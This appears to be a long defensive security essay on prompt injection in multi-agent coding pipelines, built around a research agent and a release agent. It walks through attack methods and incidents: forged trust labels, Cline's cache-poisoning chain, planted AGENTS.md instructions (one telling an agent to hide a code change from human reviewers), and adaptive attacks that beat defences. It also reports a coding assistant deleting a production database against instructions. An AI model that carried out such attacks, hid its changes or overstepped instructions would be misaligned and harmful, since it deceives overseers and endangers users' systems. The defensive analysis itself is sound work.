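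However, the subagents in the delegation attacks had applied the instruction hierarchy correctly. They followed a user message, as they were trained to do, but the message was wrongly labelled. A model that followed the hierarchy more strictly would have done the same. Correcting the label is a job for the harness and the pipeline's designers. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* guide for developers similarly recommends designing workflows so that untrusted data never directly drives an agent's behaviour.

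Better models can still help. A research agent that recognises a planted command can leave it out of the brief, and a release agent can refuse a harmful request whatever its rank. A further experiment by He and colleagues provides some evidence of such refusals. They used the delegation attack to install a custom subagent, whose instructions the harness then loaded at the system-effective level. In one version, the instructions openly contained harmful code for the subagent to insert into the to-do application. Without automatic review, Claude Code refused in all 13 cases, Codex and Kimi each completed seven objectives, and OpenCode completed all 13.

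In the other version, the instructions only told the subagent to add a call to a separate script, which contained the harmful code. All six harnesses, including Claude Code, then completed all 13 objectives.

Claude Code's refusals depended on the harmful code being visible in the instructions. A request to move the project to version 3.1 of the networking library contains no such code and looks like the release agent's ordinary work. The agent has little reason to question the request unless it knows that the recommendation came from a stranger's forum comment.

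## Why a system prompt that says "verified" guarantees nothing

The release agent in the running example has even less reason to question the brief, because the team's standing instructions describe all of the brief's findings as verified, although no step of the pipeline checks them. Calling the findings verified does not make the handoff safer and probably does harm, though the team may hope it helps or at least assume it is harmless.

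### Verification, attestation and assertion

*Verification* means checking the particular data in a way that could have failed. If the harness looks up the brief's version number in the package registry, that is verification, because the registry might not contain that version.

An *attestation* is a signed statement that a named party handled or produced particular data. The research agent's harness could sign each brief with a secret key. The release agent's harness could then confirm that the brief came from the research agent and that nobody altered it on the way.

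An assertion is only a sentence. Anyone can write one, and a false one takes no more effort than a true one.

Checking the signature on an attestation confirms who sent the brief, but not that its findings are correct. If the research agent believed the forum comment about version 3.1, the signature would be valid and the finding would still be false. The signature check would at least catch a forged or altered brief, whereas the team's system prompt calls the findings "verified" no matter who sent the brief or what it contains.

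### The argument in four premises

1. The team wrote the sentence before the brief existed.
2. The release agent gets the same sentence with a poisoned brief (one that an attacker has influenced) as with a good one.
3. No mechanism in the pipeline makes the sentence true.
4. The release agent has no way to tell whether the sentence is true.

It follows that the release agent learns nothing from the sentence about the brief it has just received.

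The first premise would not be enough on its own, since people can write true sentences in advance. Suppose the team changes the harness to check every brief and withhold those that fail. The sentence "all findings have passed our check" would then be true of every brief that arrives, even though someone wrote it months earlier. But all the protection would come from the check, since the harness would withhold the same briefs if the team deleted the sentence. The running example has no check, so deleting the sentence would not change which briefs get through.

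One could dispute the fourth premise because the release agent has a shell and may be able to read the library's source code, so it could check a finding itself. But it would then be learning from its own check, not from the sentence. An agent that believes someone has already verified the findings also has less reason to check them.

Developers who describe data as verified have often verified it, so a model that has only its prompt to go on might reasonably infer that a check exists upstream. But the team knows there is no check, so it has no grounds for the same inference.

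### The same argument in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose that 2% of briefs are poisoned, and let V stand for the release agent reading that the findings are verified. (The 2% is an illustration, not a measured rate.) Then

P(poisoned | V) = P(V | poisoned) × P(poisoned) / P(V)

The sentence is in the system prompt on every run, so P(V | poisoned) and P(V) both equal 1. P(poisoned | V) is therefore 1 × 0.02 / 1 = 0.02. Reading "verified" leaves the chance that the brief is poisoned at 2%.

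Suppose the team installs a real check, which catches 90% of poisoned briefs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. Out of 10,000 briefs, 200 are poisoned and 9,800 are good. The check lets through 20 of the poisoned ones and 9,310 of the good ones, so about 0.2% of the briefs that pass are poisoned. It also rejects 490 good briefs, which someone has to review or redo.

If an attacker learns to pass the check every time, all 200 poisoned briefs get through.

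| | Poisoned briefs that get through | Good briefs that get through | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |
| Real check | 20 | 9,310 | 0.2% |
| Real check that the attacker can always pass | 200 | 9,310 | 2.1% |

The last share is slightly higher than with no check, because the check still removes good briefs and no longer removes any poisoned ones.

The real check helps because a poisoned brief is only about a tenth as likely to pass it as a good one. The system prompt's "verified" sentence accompanies poisoned and good briefs alike, so its ratio is exactly 1, however emphatic its wording. The team measured the check's 90% catch rate on particular attacks, and attackers can switch to others.

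### Whether the sentence does harm

The system prompt's uninformative "verified" statement would be harmless if the release agent ignored it, but a system message outranks the brief. Suppose the research agent honestly writes that the claim about version 3.1 comes from a single forum comment and is unconfirmed. The release agent then receives this caveat in a user message and a statement contradicting it in the system message. A model that follows the instruction hierarchy more closely would presumably be more likely to disregard the caveat.

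The closest experiment is in *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026). Hu tested 11 models as *monitors*, which read a proposed action and a short note, then approve or refuse the action. Hu wrote 40 actions that would be legitimate only with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard. The note came in four versions. One made no claim about authorisation, and the other three stated that the action was authorised. Of those three, one marked the claim "UNVERIFIED" and named the agent making it, one left the claim unmarked, and one marked it "VERIFIED". The table shows how often five of the monitors approved.

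| Monitor | No claim | Marked "UNVERIFIED" | No mark | Marked "VERIFIED" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |

All 11 monitors approved more often when the note contained a "VERIFIED" claim than when it contained no claim, although nobody had verified anything. A plain statement that the action was authorised raised approval about as much. Gemma approved more often even when the claim was marked "UNVERIFIED".

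The effect also appeared on requests Hu had not written. On harmful prompts from WildGuard, a safety benchmark, average approval across nine models rose from 15.6% with no claim to 36.5% with a "VERIFIED" claim. On unsafe tool calls from another benchmark, ATBench, it rose from 53.0% to 76.4%.

This makes it likely that the team's sentence does some harm, but the experiment differs from the running example. Hu varied a note about permission for one action, not a standing sentence in the system prompt about the truth of research findings. Most of the models were also small and old by late 2026. A direct test would give a current release agent the same briefs with and without "verified" in its system prompt and count how many poisoned briefs it acted on in each case. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

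### A forged "trusted content" section in Gemini CLI

An attacker can also supply the reassuring label. Google publishes an add-on that runs Gemini CLI inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed that he and researchers from Johns Hopkins University had made the add-on leak a secret key.

In Guan's account, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the add-on put an issue's title, body and comments into the agent's prompt under the heading "Additional Content". The attacker only had to open an issue and comment on it. According to Black & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a summary of the disclosure, the attacker added a forged "Trusted Content" block after the genuine content. The agent ignored its safety instructions and posted its key in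 a public comment.

The harness wrote one heading and a stranger wrote the other, but both reached the model as text in the same prompt. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a Help Net Security report on a 2026 review by the security non-profit OWASP, explains that models process the system prompt, the user's request and retrieved text as a single stream of tokens, with no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data.

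The Gemini case does not show how much the forged heading contributed, because the attack also used increasingly forceful comments. Forged labels can also backfire, as when the fake approval that Safin and colleagues planted made their Validator suspicious. In the running example, though, the team's own standing instructions to the release agent would support a forged label. If an attacker's page described its claim about version 3.1 as "verified against the maintainers' advisory" and the research agent repeated this in the brief, the wording would match those instructions.

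The attackers did not always need a forged label. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the same Google add-on in which the prompt marked the user's text as untrusted. Gemini CLI also added its own safety rules, and the agent could run only commands from a short list. A request that looked like an ordinary bug report still led the agent to disclose credentials. The researchers' automated tool found 4,174 GitHub workflows that it could hijack.

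Google responded to Guan's report by adding more "guardrail prompts", according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan pointed out that the agent still had the same tools.

### Would a warning work better?

The team could replace its claim that the findings are verified with an accurate warning that they come from the open web and nobody has checked them. If the false claim makes a model more trusting, the warning might make it more careful.

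Experiments support this up to a point. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) studied agents that receive messages from other agents through A2A, a standard protocol. Each message asked the agent to install a program that would send out sensitive information. Strong labels describing the sender as untrusted raised the rate of outright refusal by 56 to 61 percentage points. Weaker labels raised it by about a quarter to a half as much.

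Han also made some messages appear to come from the local user by adding a forged line. Overall, this reduced the strong label's benefit but did not eliminate it, and the effect differed between harnesses. The agent's memory mattered more than any label. Records of earlier successes made the model more likely to comply with the request, and records of failures made it less likely.

Warnings can also lead monitors to reject harmless requests. In Hu's experiment, the "UNVERIFIED" mark reduced Llama's approval of such requests from 70% to 40%. Hu also instructed the monitors to accept an authorisation only if someone had explicitly verified it. Two of the Qwen models then approved no more often when the "UNVERIFIED" mark was missing, as intended. A smaller Qwen model became more sensitive to the missing mark, and Llama rejected many more harmless requests even when their authorisation was marked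 as verified.

The Bayes example helps explain these drawbacks. Like the "verified" sentence, a warning is the same on every run, so the chance that a brief is poisoned stays at 2%. The warning can make the release agent more cautious, but it does so for all 10,000 briefs, including the 9,800 good ones, because it doesn't help the agent tell good briefs from poisoned ones.

An instruction can also fail without an attacker. Help Net Security reports that in 2025, a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

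### How well current models resist planted commands

A stronger form of the objection relies on better models as well as better prompts, since models have become much more resistant to injection. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's report on its tests of a model), Anthropic lists injection robustness as the area of agent safety with the largest gains over Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives some of the card's figures, including results on a test by the security company Gray Swan.

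*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own scores for the model, which were 99.99% for robustness against direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% against indirect injection, a failure rate of about 2.9% for the latter. Gray Swan has since launched an independent tracker, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report its results.

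| Model | Test | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection score | about 2.9% | Cross |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attacks | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
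| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attacks | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The tests differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. The gap between the best models and the last two is far too large for differences in the tests to explain. A team that hosts an open-weight model itself should probably expect results nearer the bottom of the table.

Results for the same model can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

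Even the best figures don't quite measure the situation in the running example. Indirect injection tests measure how a model handles commands in outside material, but the release agent receives the brief as a user message. In experiments by He and colleagues, that change removed most of the resistance. GPT-6 Sol's near-perfect score on direct attacks would not help either, because the false sentence is in the system prompt, which the hierarchy trains the model to believe.

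### What happens when attackers adapt

Most injection success rates are measured with a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

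Two of the defences work through the prompt, much as the team's warning would. *Spotlighting* uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do ordinary tasks while reading planted attacks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The researchers then used a search program in which a language model kept proposing variations on an attack, which raised the success rate above 95% for both defences.

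In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers also produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. One attack that beat prompt sandwiching presented the harmful steps as a prerequisite for the user's task. "Run this script before upgrading" has the same structure. Repeating the user's request does little against such an attack, because the model still treats the harmful steps as part of it.

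If the team had measured its real check only against the fixed attacks, it might have recorded a 99% catch rate even though the check caught fewer than 5% of adapted attacks. This is close to the last row of the Bayes table.

The study by Nasr and colleagues assumes a stronger attacker than the running example does, with large amounts of computing power and many attempts with feedback. The attacker here writes one page and never sees the release agent's response. This attacker would have to rehearse on a similar pipeline, which is feasible when the harness is a public product but gives less certain results. The models in the study are also from 2025 or earlier.

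A more recent case suggests the pattern continues. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an Anthropic-commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this mode, and it succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

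Rehberger arranged his website and its files so that the agent's own reasonable steps led it to run his code. The site contained no requests to do anything harmful, so a warning to ignore instructions in web pages would have had nothing to block.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too high on the commonly used robustness evaluations for those tests to reveal much more. The company has therefore trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

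The team should still replace "verified" with an accurate warning, which takes a minute and will probably stop some attacks. But it should not rely on the warning to protect the publishing token. In guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, security specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, also write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and that "the model is never the control".

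### What if the research agent really did check?

The team might reply that the system prompt's claim of verification is true, because the research agent is a capable model and may have compared several sources before recommending a version.

Comparing sources defeated the simplest attack in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. It helps much less when the attacker wrote several of the sources, or when hardly anyone else has covered the subject.

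A careful attacker can also make a page survive a partial check. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes 44 tasks for testing whether search agents endorse manipulated web content. The instructions for generating the hostile pages required background facts, such as regulations and basic statistics, to be verifiable. Only the central claim about the attacker's target was adversarial. An agent that spot-checked such a page could confirm several background facts and become more confident in the whole page. A page about the networking library could give the correct release dates, describe the security hole accurately, and be wrong only about which version fixes it.

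The research agent's own check is useful only if the agent marks poisoned briefs as confirmed less often than good ones. In the Bayes example, suppose it marks the findings as confirmed in 95% of good briefs. If planted pages fool it into also marking 95% of poisoned briefs, the chance that a marked brief is poisoned remains 2%. If it marks only 10% of poisoned briefs, the chance falls to about 0.2%, the same as with the real check. To tell poisoned briefs from good ones, the agent needs evidence that the attacker could not write, such as the library's source code.

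Even when the research agent expresses doubt, that doubt may be lost in the handoff. Hu examined whether language models keep an "unverified" caveat when they shorten a message. The models lost the caveat entirely in 10% to 13% of summaries and in 36% to 90% of outputs that compressed the message into a memory note.

Hu then put a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor in sequence. The three monitors tested approved at most 5% of the risky actions when the caveat was intact, but 57% to 81% after the summariser and memory compressor had processed the message.

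A better summariser raised the share of messages that kept some wording about verification from 59% to 98%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. In some of these messages, the summariser stated the authorisation as the main point and moved the caveat to the end, where it was no longer clearly attached to the claim.

Naming the source of a claim is not a reliable substitute for a caveat. Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of the risky actions when the wording was "UNVERIFIED" and 87% when it was "requester-reported". So accurately attributing the claim about version 3.1 to a forum user may do little to make the release agent cautious. Even if the research agent added a clear caveat, the team's standing instructions would contradict it.

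### Adding a second model to review the brief

The team could also have another model read each brief and reject suspicious ones, which the sentence in the system prompt cannot do. A reviewer that doesn't have to finish the upgrade may notice that a setup script from an unfamiliar address is odd in a list of upgrade steps.

A second reviewer adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each catches 90% of poisoned briefs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If their errors are independent, only 2 of the 200 poisoned briefs pass both, and about 0.02% of the briefs that get through are poisoned. If the second reviewer misses every poisoned brief that the first one missed, 20 still pass and the share stays at about 0.2%, so the team has paid for another model without any benefit.

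The two reviewers' errors are likely to overlap. Both reviewers read the same brief, so neither has the information to recognise that "version 3.1 is the patched one" is false. A sentence that persuades one model may also persuade another. An unsupported claim of authorisation raised the approval rate of all 11 of Hu's monitors, which came from several developers. Hu's main results are average rates for each monitor, so they don't measure how often two monitors approved the same risky action, but they give little reason to assume that the errors are independent.

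The reviewer also reads text that the attacker has influenced, so it too could follow a planted command. Or it could inherit a wrong label from the harness, as did the automatic reviewers that He and colleagues tested.

Choosing a reviewer from a different developer might reduce the overlap a little, but giving it different evidence would probably help more. A reviewer that also receives the maintainers' security advisory could check the brief against it and find that the fix is in version 3.2. If the advisory lists the patched version in a fixed format, an ordinary program could do the same check, and no wording in the brief could change the result.

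## How a shared workspace carries untrusted data past the handoff

A reviewer that reads the brief can stop only what is in it. The research agent, or a script it runs, can also leave untrusted data where the release agent will later look, so an attack may succeed even if the brief is completely accurate.

Suppose the team starts both agents in the same copy of the project so that the research agent can see which version of the networking library the product uses. The changelog skill runs its extraction script there. The stranger who wrote the script also made it add a line to the project's build script. The research agent doesn't notice the change and correctly recommends version 3.2. A second model compares the brief with the maintainers' advisory and approves it. The release agent then builds the product, which runs the added line in a shell where the publishing token is readable.

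A *channel* here means anything that one stage can write and a later stage reads. The brief is one channel, and project files, caches, configuration and installed packages are others. Checking messages doesn't cover these other channels because their contents are already in the workspace when the next stage starts. Splitting the work between two agents was meant to ensure that an attacker who takes over the research agent can reach the release agent only through the brief, which holds only if the brief is the only channel.

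### How an issue title could reach Cline's release job

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with millions of installations. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's account of the events, and *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) is the account of Adnan Khan, the security researcher who had warned the company.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automated job to their GitHub repository to sort and answer new issues. The job ran a Claude agent with shell access, and its settings let any GitHub user start it by opening an issue. The harness copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt.

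The developers had limited the damage this agent could do directly. Its GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change the code. According to Khan, the only secret directly exposed to it was the key for using Anthropic's models. Cline's publishing tokens belonged to other jobs, including one that published a test version every night.

But the two jobs shared a cache. GitHub Actions lets jobs save files, such as downloaded libraries, so later jobs start faster. Any job that runs on a repository's default branch can read and write that branch's cache, even if the job's configuration doesn't include caching. The nightly release job loaded its libraries from this cache.

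An attacker could not simply overwrite a saved entry, because GitHub doesn't allow it, and the sorting job had no permission to delete one. There was a way around this. When a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub removes the entries that have gone unused the longest. It used to do this once every 24 hours, but since 20 November 2025 it has done it immediately. That made the following attack possible from a single issue:

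1. The attacker opens an issue whose title persuades the agent to install a package. The package's installation script runs the attacker's code, and the model has no chance to inspect it first.
2. The code fills the cache with junk until GitHub removes the genuine entries.
3. The code saves poisoned entries under the names that the nightly job will look for.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job restores the poisoned entries. The attacker's code now runs in a job that has the publishing tokens.

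The nightly job checked only the name of each cache entry. The name included a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file that lists the project's exact library versions, and according to a comment in the configuration, the job was to reuse an entry only if that file matched exactly. Anyone who could write to the cache could save any contents under a matching name, so the check did not verify the contents.

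The tokens in the nightly job could also publish production releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher, not to a single extension, and Cline used one publisher for both nightly and production versions. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline published the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool as the same package. Cline told Khan that its production release jobs required a maintainer's approval, and Khan found that the production job did not use the cache, but neither precaution protected against someone who stole a token from the nightly job.

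### The disclosure and the unauthorised package

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February. He published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable jobs and began replacing its tokens.

Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces. For npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked npm's token-management page for the organisation, which omitted the exposed token and showed no active ones.

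On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the two marketplaces. He forwarded it to Cline, which replied the next day that every earlier token had been revoked. Cline had checked a page where this token could not appear, so the check would have passed whether or not the token was revoked. Trying to use the old token would have shown at once that it still worked.

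At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change from the previous release was an added installation script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. By the time Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the right token, the unauthorised version had been live for about eight hours.

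The harm was small. Rizwan reports that the package contained no malicious code, and that an audit of every release since 21 December found no other unauthorised version. But the intruder chose the payload, and the same installation script could have fetched a program that stole developers' passwords. npm would still have accepted the package, because the token was valid.

### What is known about the theft

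Khan tested only the first step of the attack, using a copy of the repository and his own model key. The agent ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The evidence for the later steps varies in strength.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An issue title could make the agent run an outsider's code | Khan demonstrated it on a copy, and Rizwan accepts it |
| That code could poison the nightly job's cache and reach the tokens | Both describe how it would work, and neither reports a test on Cline |
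| Someone did poison the cache | Khan infers it from failed nightly runs |
| The thief obtained the npm token this way | Inference |
| The exposed token stayed active after 9 February | Rizwan confirms it |
| Someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 | Rizwan confirms it |

The failed runs took place between 31 January and 3 February, before Khan published anything. In each, a routine clean-up step failed without producing any output. Khan had written a tool called Cacheract to demonstrate cache poisoning, and it takes over this same step. When the takeover goes wrong, the step fails this way, which he says hardly ever happens otherwise. He concludes that someone had poisoned the cache, possibly with his tool.

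This is good evidence of tampering but weaker evidence of theft. The silent failure is a symptom of a takeover that did not work properly, so these runs may have been failed attempts. A later, successful attempt would not have left the same trace. The anonymous email also fits the theory, since its claim about npm was plausible given that the token was still active, but it did not tell Khan how the sender got the credentials.

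Khan calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. He writes that the person who published the package was "presumably" the one who had exploited the flaw. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done and reports that a compromised token was used, but doesn't say how the thief obtained it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports without qualification that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw. Snyk's account is probably right, given the timing and the failed runs, but no published evidence traces the token from the nightly job to the thief.

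### A release stage with no model in it

The second stage of the attack Khan describes involved no language model. The nightly job was an ordinary list of commands that restored some files, built the product and published it, so the attacker had no model to persuade and no message to move to a higher rank. A more suspicious model could have refused the installation in the first stage, but better models would not have made the release job itself safer.

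Trust boundary collapse requires a stage that strangers can influence, a later stage with more authority, and an unchecked channel between them. It doesn't require two agents, or even a model in the first stage. Rizwan writes that giving a model shell access in such a job while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". He and Khan both point out that the individual techniques were old, and that the agent provided an easy new way to start.

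Cline removed the sorting agent and said that any future automation of this kind would be read-only and have no shell. It also stopped using the cache in every job that handles publishing credentials, so untrusted data can't reach those jobs through the cache, whatever the first stage contains. Khan had recommended this change, arguing that the integrity of a release matters more than a few minutes of build time.

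Cline also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Its release job now authenticates to npm through OIDC, a standard for confirming a job's identity from one service to another, and each package carries an attestation that links it to a particular job run and version of the source code. An attacker can no longer use a stolen npm token eight days after someone thought it was gone. But this change alone would not have stopped a poisoned cache from altering what the job builds. The package would still have come from the genuine job, so the attestation would have been accurate.

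### An instruction file in OpenAI's repository

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He tested each agent in its maker's own repository, with the default configuration. His attack on OpenAI's Codex resembles the running example, because two agent stages ran one after the other in the same workspace and the second had more authority.

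OpenAI used Codex to process incoming GitHub issues. As Meged explained in his talk, the first stage read the text of an issue, which any GitHub user could write, and returned a classification. Ordinary code then checked the classification. The second stage, which had a GitHub token, applied the label.

Codex also loads a file named AGENTS.md as instructions at the start of each run. Developers use it to tell the agent how their project works, for example which tests to run. In Meged's attack, the first stage wrote attacker-controlled instructions to this file. The classification was fine and passed the check. The second stage then loaded the instructions as trusted, according to Witts (2026) in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*.

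The check on the message had worked as intended, but the attack bypassed it. OpenAI had already reduced the message to a classification that a simple program could inspect, which is far stricter than a brief in free prose. The file also gave the attacker's words extra weight, because OpenAI advises its models to trust a project's instruction file more than a random web page. That advice is sensible when the project's own developers wrote the file.

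Codex had a sandbox, which limited what the agent's commands could touch and protected certain paths from changes. Help Net Security interviewed Meged before the conference, and its article *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* notes that a list of protected paths depends on assumptions about what needs protecting. Hardy found the same problem with protecting the billing file by name.

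OpenAI split the work into two jobs, each with its own copy of the repository, and made the sandbox read-only. It also added AGENTS.md to the protected files. That protects only one file, whereas separate copies stop the second job from inheriting any file the first one wrote. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, adds that OpenAI now documents AGENTS.md as untrusted input. The researchers warned that other organisations whose agents work in several passes may still be vulnerable, since OpenAI fixed only its own workflow.

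### Trusted folders in Gemini CLI

Google's Gemini CLI had a related fault that took effect before the model read anything. When older versions ran without a user present, as in GitHub Actions, they automatically trusted the workspace folder and loaded configuration and environment variables from it. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* reproduces the Google security advisory that describes this fault.

In an automated job, nobody is there to confirm that a folder is safe, and Gemini CLI trusted the folder anyway. In the running example, a settings file left by the changelog script could then change how the release agent's harness behaves, even though the file's contents never appear in the brief and the model never evaluates them.

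The advisory classes the problem as remote code execution, meaning an outsider can run commands on the machine. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, dates it to 24 April 2026 and rates its severity 10.0, the maximum. Google changed how Gemini CLI decides whether to trust a folder when no user is present, and warned that the change might break some existing jobs.

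The same advisory covers a second fault, in the list of commands the agent may run, and Meged's demonstration seems to have depended on this second fault. Help Net Security reports that he used the security settings Google recommends for jobs that process untrusted input, but that Gemini CLI failed to enforce one of the restrictions when a command ran. Google had also removed secrets from the environment of the process that ran the agent's commands, but according to Witts, that process could still read them from its parent process.

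Here the shared machine carried data in the other direction, from the part that held the secrets to the part that reads untrusted text. If the research agent can read the release agent's publishing token this way, the attacker doesn't need to influence the release agent.

Meged traces all his findings to one habit in harness design. One part decides that something is safe, and a later part with more power relies on that decision when it no longer holds. He recommends a harness that "re-validates trust at the point of consumption". Meged's company sells automated security testing, so it benefits if the flaws look serious, but the vendors' repairs suggest that they took the flaws seriously too.

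Asking a person to approve the folder is not a reliable remedy. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI remember the approval and apply it to later changes in the folder, and that the vendors confirmed that this is intended. If someone on the team approved the folder months ago, the approval also covers whatever the research agent's script wrote there this morning.

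### Installed packages

A research agent might install the new version of the networking library to see whether the project still builds. Installing a package often runs code, as it did in the Cline attack, and the package stays in the workspace for the next stage to use.

Researchers at NVIDIA built an attack on Codex that combines this channel with the instruction file. A compromised library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md. The file contained instructions for the agent to insert a five-minute delay into the program it was working on and to leave the change out of its summary for human reviewers.

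OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not add much to the existing risk of compromised dependencies. That is a fair reply for a single agent, because a malicious library that can write AGENTS.md can probably edit the program directly. However, an edit that the agent makes but omits from its summary may be harder to spot.

The reply is less convincing when the two stages have different authority. Suppose the library's code runs only while the research agent tries it out, in an environment with no publishing token, and has no direct power beyond that environment. If AGENTS.md survives until the release agent starts, the file gives the library's author influence over an agent that does have the token, which the compromised library did not provide by itself.

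### The precedent in GitHub Actions

Developers faced this problem before they used agents. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project's code, and on a public project anyone can submit one. Maintainers want to build and test the proposed code, which means running a stranger's program. They may also want to post the test results or attach a label, which requires write access to the repository.

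GitHub Actions lets a project split the work between two jobs. An unprivileged job runs the stranger's code without access to secrets. When it finishes, a privileged job starts and acts on the results, which the first job can hand over as saved files called *artefacts*. The research agent and the release agent divide their work in the same way.

GitHub Security Lab scanned open-source projects for weaknesses in such jobs and found that many privileged jobs used the artefacts without verifying their contents. An attacker could submit a pull request that produced a malicious artefact and so run code with the second job's permissions. Legit Security also found that an attacker could use such privileged jobs to modify an organisation's code or the products it builds.

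An attacker can edit the first job's definition in a pull request, including the event that starts it. GitHub then runs the edited version, and its completion starts the privileged job. Setting the first job to run only when maintainers publish a release therefore doesn't prevent the attack, though some maintainers believed it did because no outsider could publish one.

GitHub Security Lab advises treating everything from the unprivileged job as untrusted. The privileged job should unpack artefacts in a temporary folder, so that an unexpected file cannot overwrite part of the project, and should check that each value has the expected form, such as a number. In an example from GitHub's documentation, the unprivileged job hands over only the pull request number, which the privileged job uses to post a comment in the right place.

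The attacker can change even that number, because they can edit the job that saves it. If they substituted the number of someone else's pull request, it would pass a check that the value is a number, and the privileged job would post its comment on that pull request. This would be a nuisance, but much less harmful than running a stranger's code with the project's secrets.

GitHub Security Lab also warns that a job can poison the cache even after all its permissions are removed. Cline's sorting agent had few permissions and could still have poisoned the cache.

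Code or files can also change between a check and their use. In another attack that GitHub Security Lab describes, someone submits a harmless pull request, waits for a maintainer to approve it and then replaces the code before the job runs. The remedy is to name the exact commit (a fixed snapshot of the code) that the maintainer approved, instead of a branch whose contents can change. Likewise, even if the team inspects the shared workspace after the research agent finishes, a process that the changelog script left running could alter a file before the release agent uses it. The team has to inspect the same bytes that the release agent will use.

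A build machine that a team supplies itself may also keep its state from one job to the next. GitHub's own build machines are clean virtual machines that GitHub destroys after each job. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (2023), an earlier article on Khan's site, notes that GitHub advises against using team-supplied machines for public projects.

### The channels in the running example

Meged suggests that teams trace every path by which an agent's output, or anything else the agent can influence, reaches a later stage with different privileges. The table traces these paths from the research agent to the release agent in a setup where both work in the same copy of the project on one machine, and the research agent can run scripts and install packages there.

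| Channel | How an attacker's text or code gets in | How it takes effect in the release stage |
|---|---|---|
| The brief | The research agent repeats a planted command or false fact | The release agent receives it as a user message |
| Saved research, such as downloaded changelogs | The research agent keeps a copy of a poisoned page | The release agent opens the copy for details |
| Source code and build scripts | The changelog script edits them | The release agent builds and publishes the result |
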